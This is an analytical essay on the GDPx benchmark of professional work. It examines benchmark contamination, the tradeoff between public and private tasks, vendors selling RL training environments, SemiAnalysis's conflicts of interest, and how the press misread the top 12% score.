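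An outsider who wants to rerun the test also needs the harness and the exact settings. For *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) ran several well-known benchmarks and got generally lower scores than OpenAI and Anthropic had published. One reason was that the labs used their own private harnesses. The other was that SemiAnalysis ran only a subset of the tasks in most of the benchmarks to save money, and some of the subsets weren't representative. The article discloses this, which readers could not have worked out from the scores alone.

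Outsiders have full access to AgentX, SemiAnalysis's hardware test. Quilici and colleagues released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the software. SemiAnalysis also publishes instructions for running it on your own server with a public data set. Unlike AgentX, a test of professional work has answers to protect.

### Private tasks and public ones

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers.

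Publishing a benchmark's tasks makes it much easier for outsiders to find faults, but it also lets the tasks leak into models' training data. Both happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. People who read its public tasks found faults such as a test that required a particular 19-word error message that wasn't in the instructions. OpenAI had 93 programmers review the tasks and released 500 of the original 2,294 as a "verified" version. In February 2026, it stopped reporting results on that version too. According to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI had found evidence that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised some of the answers. It had also looked at 138 tasks that one of its older models kept failing, and more than half still had unfair tests.

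Private tasks are harder to memorise and imitate than public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that labs can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building RL environments that closely mimic the tasks. But when tasks are secret, outsiders have to trust the makers about whether any are faulty, and a benchmark as hard as GDPx requires a lot of that trust.

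Publishing attempts reveals some of what the benchmark keeps secret. The record of a successful attempt is likely to contain the instructions, much of the files' contents and a worked solution, so it is close to an answer key. Adding detail to the Rollouts page lets readers check more, but it also makes the page more useful to anyone collecting training data.

As a compromise, OpenAI published some of GDPval's tasks and kept the rest private. This split can also help detect contamination. If a new model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and older models didn't, it has probably seen the public ones. Benchmark makers could also let an independent auditor read the private tasks in confidence, or release old tasks once a new version has replaced them.

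### How contamination would show

A jump on one benchmark without a matching jump on similar tests is the usual warning sign. For GDPx, this comparison works best one domain at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists several tests that could be used for it, including the legal test it runs with Harvey, AA-Briefcase for office projects and Terminal-Bench-Science. For example, it would look suspicious if a model's GDPx law score rose from 0 to 25% while its score on the Harvey test stayed the same.

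It wouldn't be proof, since single-domain scores are noisy and binary grading can exaggerate a small improvement. The GDPx tasks might also need a skill that the other test doesn't measure.

Contamination from the website is an unlikely explanation for November's results, even though GPT-6.2 Astra fit the warning sign by improving far more on GDPx than on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.2, from a different lab, made a similar jump on GDPx, and Astra came out 16 days after GDPx launched, which left very little time to train on anything the site had published. The timing doesn't rule out earlier training on similar tasks, which labs can buy.

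### The companies that sell training tasks

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies sell RL environments. The simplest are copies of websites such as DoorDash, on which agents practise clicking through an order. These often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. More elaborate ones imitate office software such as Slack and Gmail. Specialists often write the tasks, expected solutions and rubrics, so the work is much the same as making a benchmark.

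Nearly all of these companies have fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Most keep their environments secret and supply them to labs under exclusive contracts.

Kourabi and Patel name Fleet, the GDPx partner for alignment, as one of the sellers. Their list ends with "many others", so some of the other 13 partners may be sellers too. Kan and colleagues begin their account of the data partners by praising RL-environment start-ups, which suggests that Fleet isn't the only seller among them.

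A model could gain from training on tasks sold by a GDPx partner even if no GDPx task leaks. Suppose a partner writes 20 finance tasks for GDPx and sells a lab 500 different ones. Because the same people wrote both sets, both may put the decisive fact in a late amendment, require the same memo layout and use graders that check the same things. Training on the 500 would raise a model's GDPx score both by teaching it to look for amendments, which would help any bank, and by teaching it the partner's habits, which help only on that partner's tasks.

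At launch, a gain of 30 points in one domain would have lifted Claude Fable 5.1 from fifth place to second, if domains count equally. An exclusive contract would give this advantage to only one lab. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies, while OpenAI buys from fewer of them but spends more on data overall. It's therefore hard to guess which lab would benefit.

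For GDPx, this is only a risk, but labs have paid for tasks that resemble a benchmark. Kan and colleagues report that Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 for science and mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam. They link this spending to Gemini 3 Pro's large improvement on that exam.

Outsiders can look for signs that a model was trained on a partner's environments in chip design and materials science, because several partners wrote tasks in those domains and the website links to a separate view for each partner. If a model gained 30 points on one chip-design partner's tasks and nothing on the other two partners' tasks, outsiders would have reason to suspect such training. The other nine domains have no second partner to compare with, so it would help to know which labs each partner sells to and whether it sells them tasks in the same field.

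Sellers of training tasks also have a reason to like low scores, since a lab can see from them what its models still need to learn. Surge AI is one such seller. In its *DAYJOB* test of tax work, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass requires 95% of the rubric. That figure may be accurate. A seller would also look bad to its customers if its tasks turned out to be broken, but that risk only keeps it honest if someone can check the tasks.

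### SemiAnalysis's own interests

A benchmark that people quote is good advertising for SemiAnalysis's other products. The free part of the article by Cloutier and colleagues twice refers readers to the firm's Tokenomics Model, a paid product that covers the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI.

SemiAnalysis also has ties to companies whose models it ranks. According to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel launches InferenceMax* (2025), Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and others backed the firm's hardware benchmark with GPU contributions worth tens of millions. That benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, advertises that OpenAI and Meta trust its data. The GPU contributions were for a different project and aren't evidence that anyone paid for a GDPx result. Early access to new models may be a more delicate matter, because a firm that wants it has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. OpenAI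 let SemiAnalysis test GPT-5.5 for weeks before its release, and in the same article Kan and colleagues complained that Anthropic hadn't yet given them its Mythos model.

SemiAnalysis disclosed much of this itself. Kan and colleagues joke that the firm is famous for "shilling Claude", and they accuse OpenAI of hiding an unflattering coding score at the bottom of an announcement. Crude favouritism seems unlikely, because the GDPx results also go against what the firm might have wanted. OpenAI leads, although the team finds its newest models very unpleasant to use. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis had published an article predicting the demise of Google's Gemini, but Carbon came second at launch, and Kan and colleagues write, "Clearly we were wrong".

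Small decisions made after seeing the scores are harder to rule out. The switch to partial grading in law and finance, for example, was sensible, but it came after the launch results. A team choosing between reasonable rules may unintentionally lean towards the one whose result looks right. For GDPx v2, SemiAnalysis could publish the rules for both rankings before it tests any models.

### What a match with impressions can show

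Kan and colleagues defend the launch ranking that excludes the three sensitive domains partly on the grounds that it matches their own impressions. This is a reasonable check for gross errors. If a model that everyone finds excellent came last, the first thing to suspect would be a broken harness.

The check can't show much more than that. The impressions the firm described in April came largely from coding, building dashboards and handling spreadsheets, so they are weak evidence of which model is best at materials science. People also look for mistakes only when a result surprises them, so mistakes that favour the expected order are more likely to go uncorrected.

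SemiAnalysis hasn't always trusted benchmark results over people's impressions. In August, Cloutier and colleagues had a combined score that ranked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, above Claude Fable 5, but they wrote that they still preferred Fable for their daily work, largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. In November, when GDPx results conflicted with impressions on Twitter, Kan and colleagues trusted GDPx.

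The two positions are compatible if GDPx is harder than the August tests and labs have had less chance to train for it. But a ranking that feels right doesn't confirm that labs have had less chance to train. A better test would be to ask chip designers, lawyers and biologists to rank the models on their own work before they see the GDPx scores.

### How the press read the 12%

Early coverage mostly treated the top score as a success rate. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site The Decoder, tells companies that even the best models fail at the vast majority of realistic assignments. AI agents wrote the article, and the site states that nobody read it before publication. Tamindir's Turkish article *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 12% of the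 tasks.

The score can't be read that way, because it isn't simply the share of attempts passed and the tasks aren't a sample of a company's ordinary work. The journalists are only partly to blame, since Kan and colleagues call the tasks representative.

Le Fil IA also took the 12% as a reason to doubt that AI will soon automate skilled jobs. Three weeks after its article appeared, the top score was 19.3%.
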